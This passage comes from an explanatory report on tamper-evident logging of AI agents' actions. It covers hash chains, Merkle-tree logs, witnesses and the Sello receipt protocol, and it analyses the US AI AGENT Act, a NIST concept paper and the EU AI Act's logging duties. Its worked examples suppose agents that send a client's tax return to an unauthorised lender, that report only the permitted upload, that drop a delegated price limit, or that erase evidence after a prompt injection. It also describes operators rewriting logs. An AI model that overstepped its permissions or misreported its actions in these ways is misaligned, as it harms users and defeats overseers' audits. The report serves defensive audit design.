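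When separate companies run the agent, the confirmation screen, the shop, the wallet and the payment processor, a copy altered by one company would conflict with the others' copies, as in Luitel's proposal. A large retailer that ran all five could change all its copies to match, and AP2 does not require it to place a copy in an independent log.

The card network might still have the Payment Mandate. If the retailer later produced a different basket, the mandate's hash would reveal the change. But the hash would not prove that the user had approved the basket, or force the retailer to produce one.

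## Receipts signed by the receiving service and kept in public logs: Sello

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol that places records of agents' requests in an independent log, which AP2 doesn't require. Sello covers any request an agent makes to another company's service, not just purchases. The service signs a receipt for each request, encrypts it and publishes it in a transparency log, an append-only public list whose entries and history outsiders can check. After that, neither the agent's operator nor the service can change the receipt without leaving a trace.

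### A hash chain of four entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. Suppose an AI agent's operator keeps such a log, and a client tells the agent to send her tax return to Fern Bank and nobody else. The agent sends it to Fern Bank and then to Moss Loans. (Both lenders and the shortened hashes below are invented.)

| Entry | Time | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
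|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Client's instruction: "Fern Bank only" | None | 3fa2 |
| 2 | 09:02 | Agent opens the tax return | 3fa2 | 91be |
| 3 | 09:04 | Agent sends it to Fern Bank | 91be | c07d |
| 4 | 09:05 | Agent sends it to Moss Loans | c07d | 58e1 |

Suppose the operator wants to make it look as if the client had approved both lenders. It changes entry 1 to "Fern Bank and Moss Loans", which changes that entry's hash to e6d4. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 3fa2, so anyone who recomputes the hashes can see the mismatch. If the operator also puts e6d4 into entry 2, the hash of entry 2 changes and entry 3 no longer matches.

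But an operator that holds the whole chain can rebuild it to the end, and the finished chain will pass every check. Sharif (2026) estimates in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed format for agents' logs, that preparing and hashing an entry takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At that rate, an operator could rebuild a chain of 10,000 entries in about a second. Signatures on the entries would stop an intruder who didn't have the signing key, but not an operator that had it.

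Hiding the disclosure to Moss Loans is even easier, because the operator only has to delete entry 4. The first three entries still form a valid chain, since no later entry contains entry 4's hash. Sharif's format ends each session with a closing entry that gives the number of entries and a combined hash. The operator could replace that entry too, so Sharif recommends storing the combined hash in a separate system.

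### What an outside copy adds

If the operator's software had sent the hash 58e1 to the client at 09:06, the operator could no longer change or delete any of the four entries unnoticed. One hash is enough because it depends on everything before it. If the client had received only 91be, the hash after the second entry, the operator could still rewrite or remove the last two. Sending hashes out more often therefore protects more of the log but takes more time. Sharif estimates that getting a timestamp from an outside authority takes 50 to 200 milliseconds and recommends handling entries in batches.

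*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) gives the entire chain of records to an independent custodian. (SCITT is an IETF framework for publishing signed statements in transparency logs.) The operator signs and numbers each record. The custodian checks the number and the previous hash, then returns a signed receipt. If the operator submits records 1, 2 and 4, the custodian rejects record 4 because record 3 is missing.

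Emirdag claims that such gaps can reveal missing records even when an attacker controls the recording software. This works only if the software numbers a record before dropping it. If the software never records the upload to Moss Loans, it can give the number 4 to the agent's next action, leaving no gap.

### Merkle trees and transparency logs

A chain also makes an old entry slow to check, because the client has to work through everything added since to connect it to the latest hash. A public log might contain millions of other people's entries. A Merkle tree shortens the check by combining hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, remains.

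With eight entries, the tree has four levels. H3–4, for example, is the hash of H3 and H4 together.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H1–8 |
| Halves | H1–4, H5–8 |
| Pairs | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
| Entries | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

Suppose the client has entry 3 and the published root. The log sends her three hashes: H4, H1–2 and H5–8. She can then check the entry herself:

1. She hashes entry 3 to get H3, then combines it with H4 to get H3–4.
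2. She combines H1–2 with H3–4 to get H1–4.
3. She combines H1–4 with H5–8 and compares the result with the published root.

If they match, entry 3 is in the log. She has not had to read any of the other seven entries.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes. According to the documentation for Quipu-Log, a logging program, that proof is 640 bytes.

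The log can also prove that it has only grown. Suppose the client saved the root, H1–4, when the log had four entries. When the log has eight, it sends her H5–8, and she combines this with her saved root. If the result is the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other sizes may need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

### Witnesses and conflicting versions

A log's operator could still keep two versions of the log, showing the client one that includes Moss Loans' receipt and an auditor one that leaves it out. Each version would have its own root, and its proofs would match that root, so the client and the auditor would notice the difference only if they compared roots.

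A witness is an independent party that makes this comparison for readers. It keeps the last root it signed, and before signing another it requires proof that the log has only had entries added since. No such proof is possible for the two conflicting versions, so an honest witness will sign only one of them. Readers reject any root signed by too few witnesses.

The number of required signatures matters because, if one were enough, the log's operator could get one version signed by one witness and a different version signed by another. If three of five witnesses must sign, any two groups of three share at least one witness. If that witness is honest, the second version cannot get three signatures.

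Witnesses check the log's history but don't check whether its entries are true. A witness that keeps only roots also can't restore a missing entry. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), a draft for the certificates that identify websites, uses similar outside signers and lets them keep full copies of the log.

### How Sello works

Figuera calls the principal the agent's owner. In the tax return example, this is the client, who has a public key for encrypting receipts and a private key for reading them. If both lenders used Sello, the upload to Moss Loans would go as follows:

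1. The company that issues the agent's access token puts the client's public key into the token and signs it.
2. The agent presents the token to Moss Loans and uploads the tax return.
3. Moss Loans checks the issuer's signature, then accepts or refuses the upload.
4. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what it received and returned.
5. It encrypts the receipt with the client's public key and signs the encrypted version with its own signing key.
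6. It sends the signed receipt to a transparency log, which returns a proof that the receipt is in the Merkle tree.
7. Later, the client hashes her copy of the token and searches the log for that hash. She checks each result's proof and signature, then decrypts it.

The client searches by token, so she can find the receipt from Moss Loans even if she has never heard of the service. She can also find it if the operator has deleted the fourth entry from its own log. Neither the agent nor the operator can forge a receipt from Moss Loans without its signing key.

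Putting the client's key in the signed token prevents a compromised agent from substituting another. If the agent could choose the key, it could have Moss Loans encrypt the receipt so the client couldn't read it.

Sello also accounts for stolen signing keys. A thief could write any date inside a forged receipt but could not backdate its addition to the log. Sello therefore rejects receipts logged at or after the key's revocation. Forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation would still pass.

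### Benchmarks and assumptions

Figuera tested Sello on a laptop, using a program that imitated the public log. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes, however large the input and output were, because it contained only their hashes. A client could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

At 1,000 requests a second, creating receipts would occupy nearly half of one processor core and produce about 40 gigabytes a day, a noticeable but manageable load for a busy service. The measurements don't include the time needed to send a receipt to a real log. Figuera suggests sending receipts in the background so that the agent doesn't wait, but a service that crashed after replying might then lose the receipt.

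The security analysis assumes that an attacker may control both the agent and its operator but has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's private key. It also assumes at least one service the agent uses is honest. The design also depends on the token issuer, which Figuera does not list among these assumptions. If the operator issued the tokens, it could insert its own public key, and the client would find receipts she could not read.

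Sello is a proposal by Figuera, an independent researcher, published as a draft in May 2026. Figuera also wrote the software and ran the benchmarks, and calls the security analysis informal. The paper compares Sello with seven other systems and finds that none has all four of Sello's main properties. It gives one of them, Signet, a "no" for signing by the receiving service, but also says that Signet servers sign their responses with their own keys. The claim that Sello is the first system with all four properties therefore needs some caution, though this doesn't affect whether Sello works.

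### Missing receipts

A missing receipt is hard to notice because a client who finds no receipt may conclude that nothing happened. If the agent emailed the tax return to Moss Loans instead of using its Sello service, there would be no receipt. Figuera calls this the protocol's most fundamental limitation in one part of the paper, but says the same of services' lack of incentive in another.

A log can also return incomplete search results. If it holds 20 receipts for the client's token and returns 10, all 10 will pass her checks. A Merkle proof confirms that an entry is in the log, but not that the log has returned every matching entry. The omission may be accidental. Sigstore's public log, which Sello uses as its reference log, may need extra software before anyone can search it by token hash.

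The client could avoid depending on the search by downloading the whole log, but that would be impractical for most people if a single busy service added 40 gigabytes a day. Services could instead publish every receipt in several logs, or a log could sign a statement that its results were complete, but the current version of Sello requires neither.

Figuera also suggests that selected services could publish regular "heartbeat" messages even when the agent made no requests, so that missing messages would look suspicious. The operator might be able to block these messages, and they would not show whether the agent had emailed a company outside the selected group.

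Collusion causes a similar problem. If Moss Loans had paid the operator for clients' documents, Moss Loans could leave out the receipt or publish a false one. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from every service involved in an action, but only Moss Loans would have received this upload.

Even honest services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera asks why any service would issue them in 2026 and answers, "they wouldn't". No service had adopted them when the draft appeared. Issuing a receipt also uses resources, and the receipt may become evidence against the service.

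Figuera sees three possible incentives: a legal requirement, payment systems that settle only with services that issue receipts, and customers who prefer such services. The second looks the most practical for purchases, since AP2 already requires receipts from shops and payment processors. It would help little with the tax return, because the agent paid Moss Loans nothing.

### Whether a receipt shows permission

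Moss Loans' receipt would be strong evidence that it received something from the client's agent. To confirm that this was her tax return, the client would need an exact copy of what the agent sent, because the receipt contains only its hash. Even with that copy, she could prove only that the agent had disclosed the return. The receipt would look the same if she had approved Moss Loans, because it has no standard field for her instruction or its limits.

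In the result field, "success" means that Moss Loans accepted the upload and "denied" would mean that it had refused, so neither value shows what the client wanted.

The link to the token helps more. If the token named Fern Bank as the only permitted recipient, the token and the receipt together would show that the upload broke this limit and that Moss Loans accepted a token it should have refused. Moss Loans would then have another reason not to publish the receipt. If the token allowed uploads to any lender, as broad tokens often do, the client's narrower instruction would appear in neither document.

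Sello lets services add their own fields. Moss Loans could include the hash of a signed mandate naming the permitted recipients, much as AP2's receipts refer to a mandate. The receipt would then link evidence of the act to evidence of what the client had permitted. But the client would first need to sign such a mandate, and the agent would need to show it to Moss Loans.

Sharif's format comes closer to recording permission. For systems that EU law classifies as high-risk, it requires a record of the authorisation decision before an agent moves money. In Sharif's sample session, a gateway (a program that agents' requests pass through) approves a £500 transfer under "payment-policy-v3.2", and the payment starts 10 milliseconds later. This is evidence that the company's policy allowed the transfer, but the sample doesn't show who asked for it.

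The label "pre_execution" does not prove that a record was written beforehand. Another entry in the same sample has this label but includes the duration of the check it describes, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance. This is probably a mistake in the example. In a real dispute, a timestamp from an outside authority would be more convincing than the recorder's own label.

Emirdag's format has fields for the agent's permissions, the chain of delegation, the principal's intent and any purchase limits. All are optional at the lowest level, which requires only identifiers for the agent and operator and a valid signature from the operator. A record can therefore pass every check without any evidence that the agent had permission.

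### Where other designs put the recorder

The main alternatives to Sello differ in who writes the record. This affects which actions they can cover and what may be missing.

| Design | Who writes the record | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Right to History*, by Zhang | A program on the owner's computer | Can cover actions that never reach an outside service | Relies on the agent's account of what it did |
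| *Agent Audit Trail*, by Sharif | Preferably a separate gateway or monitor | Can record a decision before the act | The operator may control the recorder |
| *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, by Emirdag | The operator, with an outside custodian | The custodian's copy exposes later changes | The operator chooses what to submit |
| The audit architecture of Kühlewind and Birkholz | The user's software, the agent and each service | Investigators can compare several accounts | Every company has to take part |
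| Sello, by Figuera | The receiving service | The agent and operator can't forge a receipt | There is no receipt unless the service takes part |

Zhang's program would suit a client who runs the agent on her own computer. However, the agent carries out its actions itself and only then reports them to the program, which checks the format of the report but not whether it is true. An agent could send the tax return to both lenders and report sending it only to Fern Bank.

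Zhang's program also does not record refused actions. In a test of 20 actions, it recorded the 15 within the agent's limits but not the other five. The client would probably want to know that her agent had tried to contact Moss Loans, even if it failed. Zhang argues that attempts use up a limited budget, which would discourage repeated probing. But in the process the paper describes, the program refuses a forbidden action before deducting anything from the budget.

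Its records of human approval are better. The client can require approval for certain actions, and the program then logs the agent's request and her answer. If she approved sending a file to Moss Loans, the log entry would be much stronger evidence of permission than a Sello receipt. But she could show an outsider that she hadn't rewritten the log only if she had published its root elsewhere.

Sharif recommends a recorder separate from the agent once an outside authority has verified the agent's identity. He claims that such a recorder has "no incentive to omit or alter records", which is too strong. In the sample session, the agent and the gateway both have addresses belonging to the same invented company, Acme, so the gateway is separate from the agent but apparently not from its operator. Sharif also makes a better suggestion, that an outside auditor could run a second, append-only copy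 and software could regularly compare the two.

None of the three internet drafts, by Sharif, Emirdag, and Kühlewind and Birkholz, is an adopted standard. Individuals can submit drafts to the IETF without its endorsement, and each draft lasts up to six months unless its authors update it. Sharif intends the draft to become a standard, but the IETF's page for its first version lists it as an individual submission with no approved status. Emirdag's draft was due to expire on 15 October 2026, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's on 19 November. Companies can test these designs, but the formats are likely to change.

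### Following a task through several agents

A receipt from Moss Loans would identify the token but not every agent that had handled the task. Kühlewind and Birkholz address this by giving all records for a task the same trace ID. Each record also has a parent ID, which points to the record that led to it, and a list of everyone in the chain of delegation.

Suppose the client's agent had passed the job to a filing agent, which passed it to an upload agent. Under this design, the records might look like this:

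| Record | Parent | Content | Chain of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | The client permits sending the file to Fern Bank only | Client |
| B | A | Her agent lets a filing agent send it to Fern Bank until 09:30 | Client, her agent, filing agent |
| C | B | The filing agent tells an upload agent to send it to "suitable lenders" | Client, her agent, filing agent, upload agent |
| D | C | The upload agent sends it to Moss Loans | Client, her agent, filing agent, upload agent |
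| E | D | Moss Loans accepts it | Client, her agent, filing agent, upload agent |

An investigator could start with Moss Loans' record and follow the parent IDs back to the client. Record B still includes the limit to Fern Bank, but record C does not. The upload agent followed the instruction it received, so the mistake began with the filing agent.

The links can also reveal missing entries. If the filing agent's operator withheld record C, record D would still refer to it. But if nobody handed over D or E, none of the remaining records would point to them. This is the same weakness that let the operator remove the last entry from the hash chain.

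Comparing linked records can also expose contradictions. In the draft's calendar example, the user approves write access at 10:02, but another record with the same trace ID shows the agent already using that permission at 10:00. The samples are meant to illustrate the format, so they may not describe a single coherent task, but in a real case investigators would need to explain the discrepancy.

### Privacy and deletion

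Sello encrypts the contents of a receipt, but the log still shows which service signed it and the hash of the token. If the client's agent used the same token at both lenders, anyone reading the log could see that one customer had dealt with Fern Bank and Moss Loans. If the service were a clinic or a debt adviser, its name alone could reveal a lot about the customer.

A company that had received the token could learn more by hashing it and searching the log. Moss Loans, for example, could discover that the same client had also approached Fern Bank. A separate token for each service would prevent this, but the client would have to keep every token to find all her receipts.

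Kühlewind and Birkholz face a similar problem because trace IDs and delegation chains reveal how companies work together. They suggest using different identifiers for different services, encrypting identifiers so that only certain auditors can read them, or replacing the chain with a code when a request leaves a company. These measures protect privacy but make it harder for a customer or another company to trace a task without help.

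Encryption also makes receipts harder to use in a dispute. Moss Loans signs the encrypted version, so a court would need a way to confirm what the client says it contains. If she handed over her private key, the court could read all her other receipts too. Figuera's protocol ends when the owner reads the receipt, but the paper suggests that a future version could also encrypt a copy for a regulator.

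Append-only logs also conflict with the right to have personal data erased under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted entry with a "tombstone", which removes the content but keeps the original hash so that the rest of the chain can still be verified. A dishonest operator could use a tombstone to hide the upload to Moss Loans, but the log would at least show that the operator had removed an entry from 09:05.

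Zhang suggests encrypting entries and destroying the key when somebody requests deletion, but has not yet built this feature. Sello's encryption could have a similar effect. If the client destroyed her private key or lost it by accident, nobody could use it to read her receipts again, including the ones she still found useful. The service's name and the token hash would stay in the log.

Emirdag forbids the custodian to delete records but also leaves erasure requests to it, without explaining how it could meet both obligations. Keeping personal data out of the log is probably safer. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future specifications to allow this, with only a hash in the public log and the content stored elsewhere. The company could then delete the content, although anyone with a copy could still show that it matched the hash.

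### When a public receipt is worth the cost

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle for most operators. By Sharif's estimates, an agent that produces 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. The harder problems are running the logs and witnesses, protecting keys, and persuading companies to publish receipts that reveal some of their customers' activity.

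Companies could reduce these costs by recording only actions with serious consequences. Emirdag's list includes moving money, changing a contract, accessing protected data and making changes that are hard to undo. The tax return would probably qualify, but a search for lenders' opening hours would not. However, an agent's operator could avoid recording an important action by classifying it as routine.

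For less important actions, an operator could keep a private log and send its latest hash to an outside party every hour. This would make older entries hard to rewrite and would reveal almost nothing about clients. It would not show that the operator had recorded everything, so it is reasonable only when clients already trust the operator to log honestly.

Sello is more useful when the operator may be dishonest or the agent's own records may be unreliable, as some of OpenAI's transcripts were. It would add much less in the PocketOS case, where Railway already agreed that its system had deleted the database. In the attack on Hugging Face, some agents used customers' credentials, so any Sello receipts would have gone to those customers, who might have noticed actions they had not requested. OpenAI would have received no warning that its agents were responsible.

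## Laws and standards that would require records of agents' actions

Figuera lists a legal requirement as one incentive that might lead services to issue receipts. Three official texts deal with records of what AI agents or systems do: a bill in the US Senate, a paper from the US standards agency and the EU's AI Act. None of them would require a receipt like Sello's. The bill has not become law, the paper is a request for comments, and the AI Act's logging duties will apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and not before December 2027.

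Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy a refurbished laptop for up to $600 from Heron, an invented marketplace with 80 million US customers. Her agent, provided by Tarn, passes the job to an agent run by another company, Quill. Quill's agent orders a new laptop for $950 through her Heron account. She notices the charge seven weeks later and complains. Heron has the order, Tarn has her instruction, and Quill has whatever Tarn's agent passed on.

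### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) presents it as a way to give trusted agents secure access to major online platforms. Its official title refers to competition and the cost of switching services, so record-keeping is just one of several duties in the bill. The official record of the bill lists Warner as the only sponsor. The bill is pending before the Senate's commerce committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

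The introduced bill seems to follow the June draft closely. Both are 25 pages long, and every section of the US Code that the official record lists for the bill also appears in the draft. Davis Wright Tremaine's account of the introduced bill describes the same right to appoint an agent, the same registration system and much the same task for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Small changes of wording could still matter. For example, the law firm refers to "real-time auditable records", where the draft has only "real-time records". Its account also doesn't mention the draft's exception for deleted records or its limits on passing authority to other agents.

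The draft covers "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, so Heron would be covered. Users would have a right to appoint these agents, and large platforms would have to provide an interface for them.

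### What the agent would have to record

Under the draft, an agent must keep real-time records of the actions it takes for the user and show them to the user on request. Tarn's record should therefore show that its agent gave the job to Quill. If Quill's agent had the same duties, its record should show the $950 order.

The duty covers actions and does not require the record to include the $600 limit. Other parts of the draft depend on the permission being written down. The definition requires authorisation to be documented and limited in scope, and the agent may not act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, would also have to make rules that let platforms verify an agent's request. But the draft does not specify who keeps the authorisation document or what it must contain.

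*A Framework for America's AI Future*, published by Senator Mark Warner's office in July 2026, adds that agents should make clear to other websites that they have valid authorisation. This would help Heron only if the authorisation included the price limit. If Heron learned only that the agent was allowed to shop for this customer, it would have no reason to refuse the $950 order.

The draft also sets no minimum period for keeping the records and does not require later changes to them to be detectable. Only the user would have a right to see the records. Heron could not demand Tarn's record under this provision, although the FTC could probably obtain it during an investigation. Heron would have no duty to record what the agent did on its platform, so the bill would not create a second, independently kept record like the one that helped investigators in the Hugging Face case.

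### Records that the user has deleted

The draft exempts records that the user has already told the agent to delete. It is unclear whether the exemption applies only to the duty to hand over records or also to the duty to keep them. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office describes it as an exception to handing them over. The difference is small in practice, because a provider that had deleted the records as instructed would have none to hand over.

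The exception lets one party to a later dispute remove evidence without anyone else's agreement, so the records would not be neutral. There is still a good privacy argument for it, since an agent's records might include a person's medical purchases, messages and debts.

The deletion could hurt the customer herself. If she cleared her history in the second week because she shares the account with her family, by the seventh week she would have lost her best evidence of the $600 limit, while Heron would still have its record of the order.

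It could also help her make a false claim. Suppose she had raised the limit to $1,000, received the laptop and then regretted buying it. She could delete the conversation, and with it Tarn's proof that she had agreed to the price.

Tarn could also misuse the exception. If its agent had made the mistake, Tarn might destroy the record and claim that she had ordered the deletion. This claim would be hard to disprove because the draft does not require a record of the deletion order. The draft also does not specify how an agent should confirm that the order came from the user. An agent might mistake hidden text on a web page for such an order and erase the evidence of a prompt injection.

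US courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. This might deter the customer from deleting anything once she had complained, but would probably not affect an innocent deletion weeks earlier.

Sharif's "tombstone", which removes an entry's content but keeps its hash, would be a reasonable compromise. The tombstone could also record when the user ordered the deletion and how the provider verified the order. The tombstone would not restore the $600 limit, but the customer could still prove the limit if she had kept her own copy of the instruction. The FTC might be able to require something like this when it writes the detailed rules.

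### Passing the job to another agent

Under the draft, an agent may not transfer a user's authority to another company's agent without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization". The agent that receives the authority must have the same duties as the one that transferred it.

Tarn would therefore have needed the customer's approval before it involved Quill. A general clause in Tarn's terms of service would probably not be enough, because the approval has to be specific and contracts cannot waive the duties. An approval from her that named Quill would also have given Tarn useful evidence.

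The draft does not require Tarn to pass on the $600 limit, or require Quill's record to refer to Tarn's. Kühlewind and Birkholz's parent IDs, which link each record to the one that led to it, could fill this gap. Without them, an investigator would have to match the two companies' records by time and product.

The rule may not apply when one company runs both agents. It covers transfers to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity", and "operated by another entity" may modify every item in that list. If so, Tarn could divide a job among its own agents without asking the user for approval. This would spare users many approval requests, but one of Tarn's agents can fail to pass on a price limit to another as easily as to one of Quill's.

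### Registration and the task for NIST

A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents used the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet the rules. The FTC or an approved certification body would then evaluate each registration within 180 days. A certification body could not belong to a single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one. Platforms could refuse unregistered agents, and the FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules.

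Warner's office says registration is meant to keep out malicious apps that pretend to serve users. Its example is the quiz app that supplied Facebook users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Heron would also learn from registration which company was responsible for an agent, but not what a customer had asked for on a particular day.

Some agents might avoid the system. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with a platform as if they were the user. The bill assumes that agents will enter through a separate "door". If Quill's agent logged in with the customer's password, Heron would have the same problem as the US banks.

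The draft's most useful provision for authority records is probably the task it gives NIST. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, NIST would have to identify open protocols, or write model standards, for several things:

- credentials that delegate limited authority and that users can revoke
- checks on an agent's identity and registration
- immediate communication of a revocation
- auditable records of agents' actions.

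A credential that allowed "one refurbished laptop, up to $600, from Heron" would let Heron reject the $950 order before charging anyone, and would give Heron its own evidence of the limit. But the draft does not itself require companies to use NIST's standards, so the use of such credentials would depend on the FTC's rules or on companies adopting the standards voluntarily.

### NIST's questions about agents inside organisations

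NIST had already begun work on some of these problems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. The concept paper was open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The paper creates no obligations, and the project is meant to produce a practical guide.

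Booth and colleagues ask how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action, how to limit an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to log actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". They also raise the question of non-repudiation, which means evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny an act. They want to link this evidence to the human authorisation behind the act. Good evidence would include the $600 limit as well as the $950 order.

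The standards the paper lists mostly cover identity and permissions. They include OAuth, the Model Context Protocol and systems for creating and cancelling accounts. None is a format for tamper-evident logs, so the project seems better prepared to establish which agent acted than to prove what its user had told it to do. One proposed area of work, tracking where an agent's prompts and other data came from, could help investigators find the web page or message that misled the agent.

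Booth and colleagues want to start with agents inside organisations because an organisation can control and observe those agents more closely. At the invented payroll company, the employer could give the coding agent its own identity, turn "test system only" into a rule, and log both the rule and the deployment. If something went wrong, the employer could cancel the agent's access immediately.

Tarn, Quill and Heron have no such common administrator. Tarn cannot configure Heron's checkout, and Heron has no particular reason to trust an identity that Quill issued. The initial project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, and Heron would see Quill's agent as one of these. Booth and colleagues leave public-facing and individual agents for possible later versions.

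This order of work seems sensible, since a company that cannot trace its own agents will struggle to give others reliable evidence. But some internal tasks also cross company boundaries. The paper suggests software development as a possible use case. A NIST guide might have helped PocketOS restrict and log its coding agent, but it could not have changed which tokens Railway offered.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the NIST paper. Galluzzo, who co-wrote the NIST paper, was due to present lessons from the responses at a conference on 10 November 2026. By the middle of that month, NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* listed a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and invited feedback with no fixed deadline. (The page now uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI.) The centre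 still had to develop a draft project description.

NIST also used the comments to write a post on weak identity practices. It wrote that many of the problems have "plagued identity management systems for decades" and recommended building on existing standards. The overly powerful token at PocketOS supports this view. The laptop order supports it less well, because even a perfectly secure login would not show Heron the $600 limit.

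More than nine months after the concept paper, the project had not reached the design stage, so the 180 days that the Senate bill would allow for standards between companies look optimistic. NIST could save time by choosing an existing protocol, and AP2 would be an obvious candidate for purchases.

### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in 2024, but its logging duties have not started to apply. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help companies and authorities identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and supervise its use.

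The Act details the minimum contents of logs only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database was searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, companies have much more freedom to decide what to log. Article 12 does not expressly require a record of what a user had permitted.

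Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Someone who uses an AI system only for personal purposes is not a deployer, so the laptop customer would have no logging duty.

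Both companies may have a stake in a later dispute, and the logging articles do not require either to make changes to the logs detectable. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by outsiders, which might protect the logs from an intruder, but a company could still alter its own. Authorities can request logs from the provider. The Act gives an affected person a right to an explanation of some decisions, but that right does not include access to the logs.

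A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties, most of which were due to apply in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

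### Whether a purchasing or coding agent is high-risk

An agent that buys laptops would not normally be high-risk under the Act, which classifies systems mainly by what they are for. Annex III covers areas such as education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement, but not ordinary shopping. The amount of money makes no difference, so an agent with permission to spend €1 million on office equipment would usually not be high-risk either.

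Part of the transaction could still be covered. If Heron offered to let the customer pay in instalments and used an AI system to assess her creditworthiness, that system would normally be high-risk. Its logs might show how it had assessed her, but probably not that she had set a $600 limit. An agent that selected people for jobs could also be high-risk, even if the company thought of it as a purchasing tool because it mostly hired contractors.

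A coding agent would not normally qualify as high-risk either. Fixing a payroll rounding error, managing bookings for car rental businesses and maintaining a tool that displays cloud costs are outside the usual categories. Writing code for a high-risk system would not automatically make the coding agent high-risk, although the company that sold the finished system would have its own duties.

An agent with a different job could be high-risk, for example if it acted as a safety component in running an electricity network or scored engineers' performance. Some listed systems are exempt because they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk, but the exemption does not apply if they profile people.

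### The three texts and the laptop purchase

The table compares the record-keeping provisions and applies each to the laptop purchase. For the Senate bill, it follows the June draft.

| Question | AI AGENT Act | NIST concept paper | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep the record? | The agent; its provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that it does | Nobody | The provider and deployer of a high-risk system |
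| Does it cover authority? | Only actions, although authorisation must be documented | It asks how to record actions and link them to human authorisation | It covers events in the system's operation |
| Must tampering be detectable? | Not expressly | It asks how to make logs tamper-proof | Not expressly |
| Who may read it? | The user, and probably the FTC in an investigation | Not specified | The companies that keep it, and authorities on request |
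| How long must it last? | No minimum, and the user can order deletion | Not specified | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| What happens in the laptop case? | Tarn must log its actions, and so must Quill if the customer approved the transfer | The initial project excludes it | There is normally no logging duty |
| What is its status? | In committee | Comments published; no draft project description | In force; logging duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

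The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping records would cover a complaint made after seven weeks, but the Act would not normally apply to the agent. The bill would apply to the agent, but Tarn might argue that it was free to discard the record after a month.

Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the draft bill does not allocate losses between consumers, sellers, platforms and ag
providers. It would only create a working group of government agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". Who bears the $950 would still depend on the payment rules and the companies' contracts.

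### The cost of keeping records

Storage would probably cost providers little, since Sharif estimates that a busy agent's records would take up a few gigabytes a year. Registration and compliance could cost much more. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so a logging fault that affected a million customers could ruin a small provider. The draft's limits on using customers' data would also restrict providers' income from advertising.

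Warner's office replies that providers could charge users, show advertisements that do not depend on tracking them, or perhaps earn commission as long as they put users' interests first. The option to register by self-declaration should also reduce the initial cost.

These replies are fairly convincing for companies but less so for individuals. Under the draft, a person who runs an agent only for their own use counts as a provider and would have to register before using the interfaces, through the same process as a company with millions of customers. An exemption for personal use, at least from registration, would be easy to justify because a user who is also the provider doesn't need protection from a dishonest provider.

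Platforms would also have costs. An agent can check a price far more often than a person would, and Warner's office gives the example of thousands of checks an hour. The draft would let platforms set reasonable limits and charge for use above them, if the fees were proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk. Providers could ask the FTC to review a fee they considered excessive. This seems fair, although small providers may struggle to pay for a dispute.

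### Surveillance

Whoever keeps a detailed record could learn a lot from it about a user's life. If the same agent handled the customer's email, shopping and bank account, Tarn could learn about an illness or a planned divorce before her family did. A thief who broke into Tarn's system could learn the same things.

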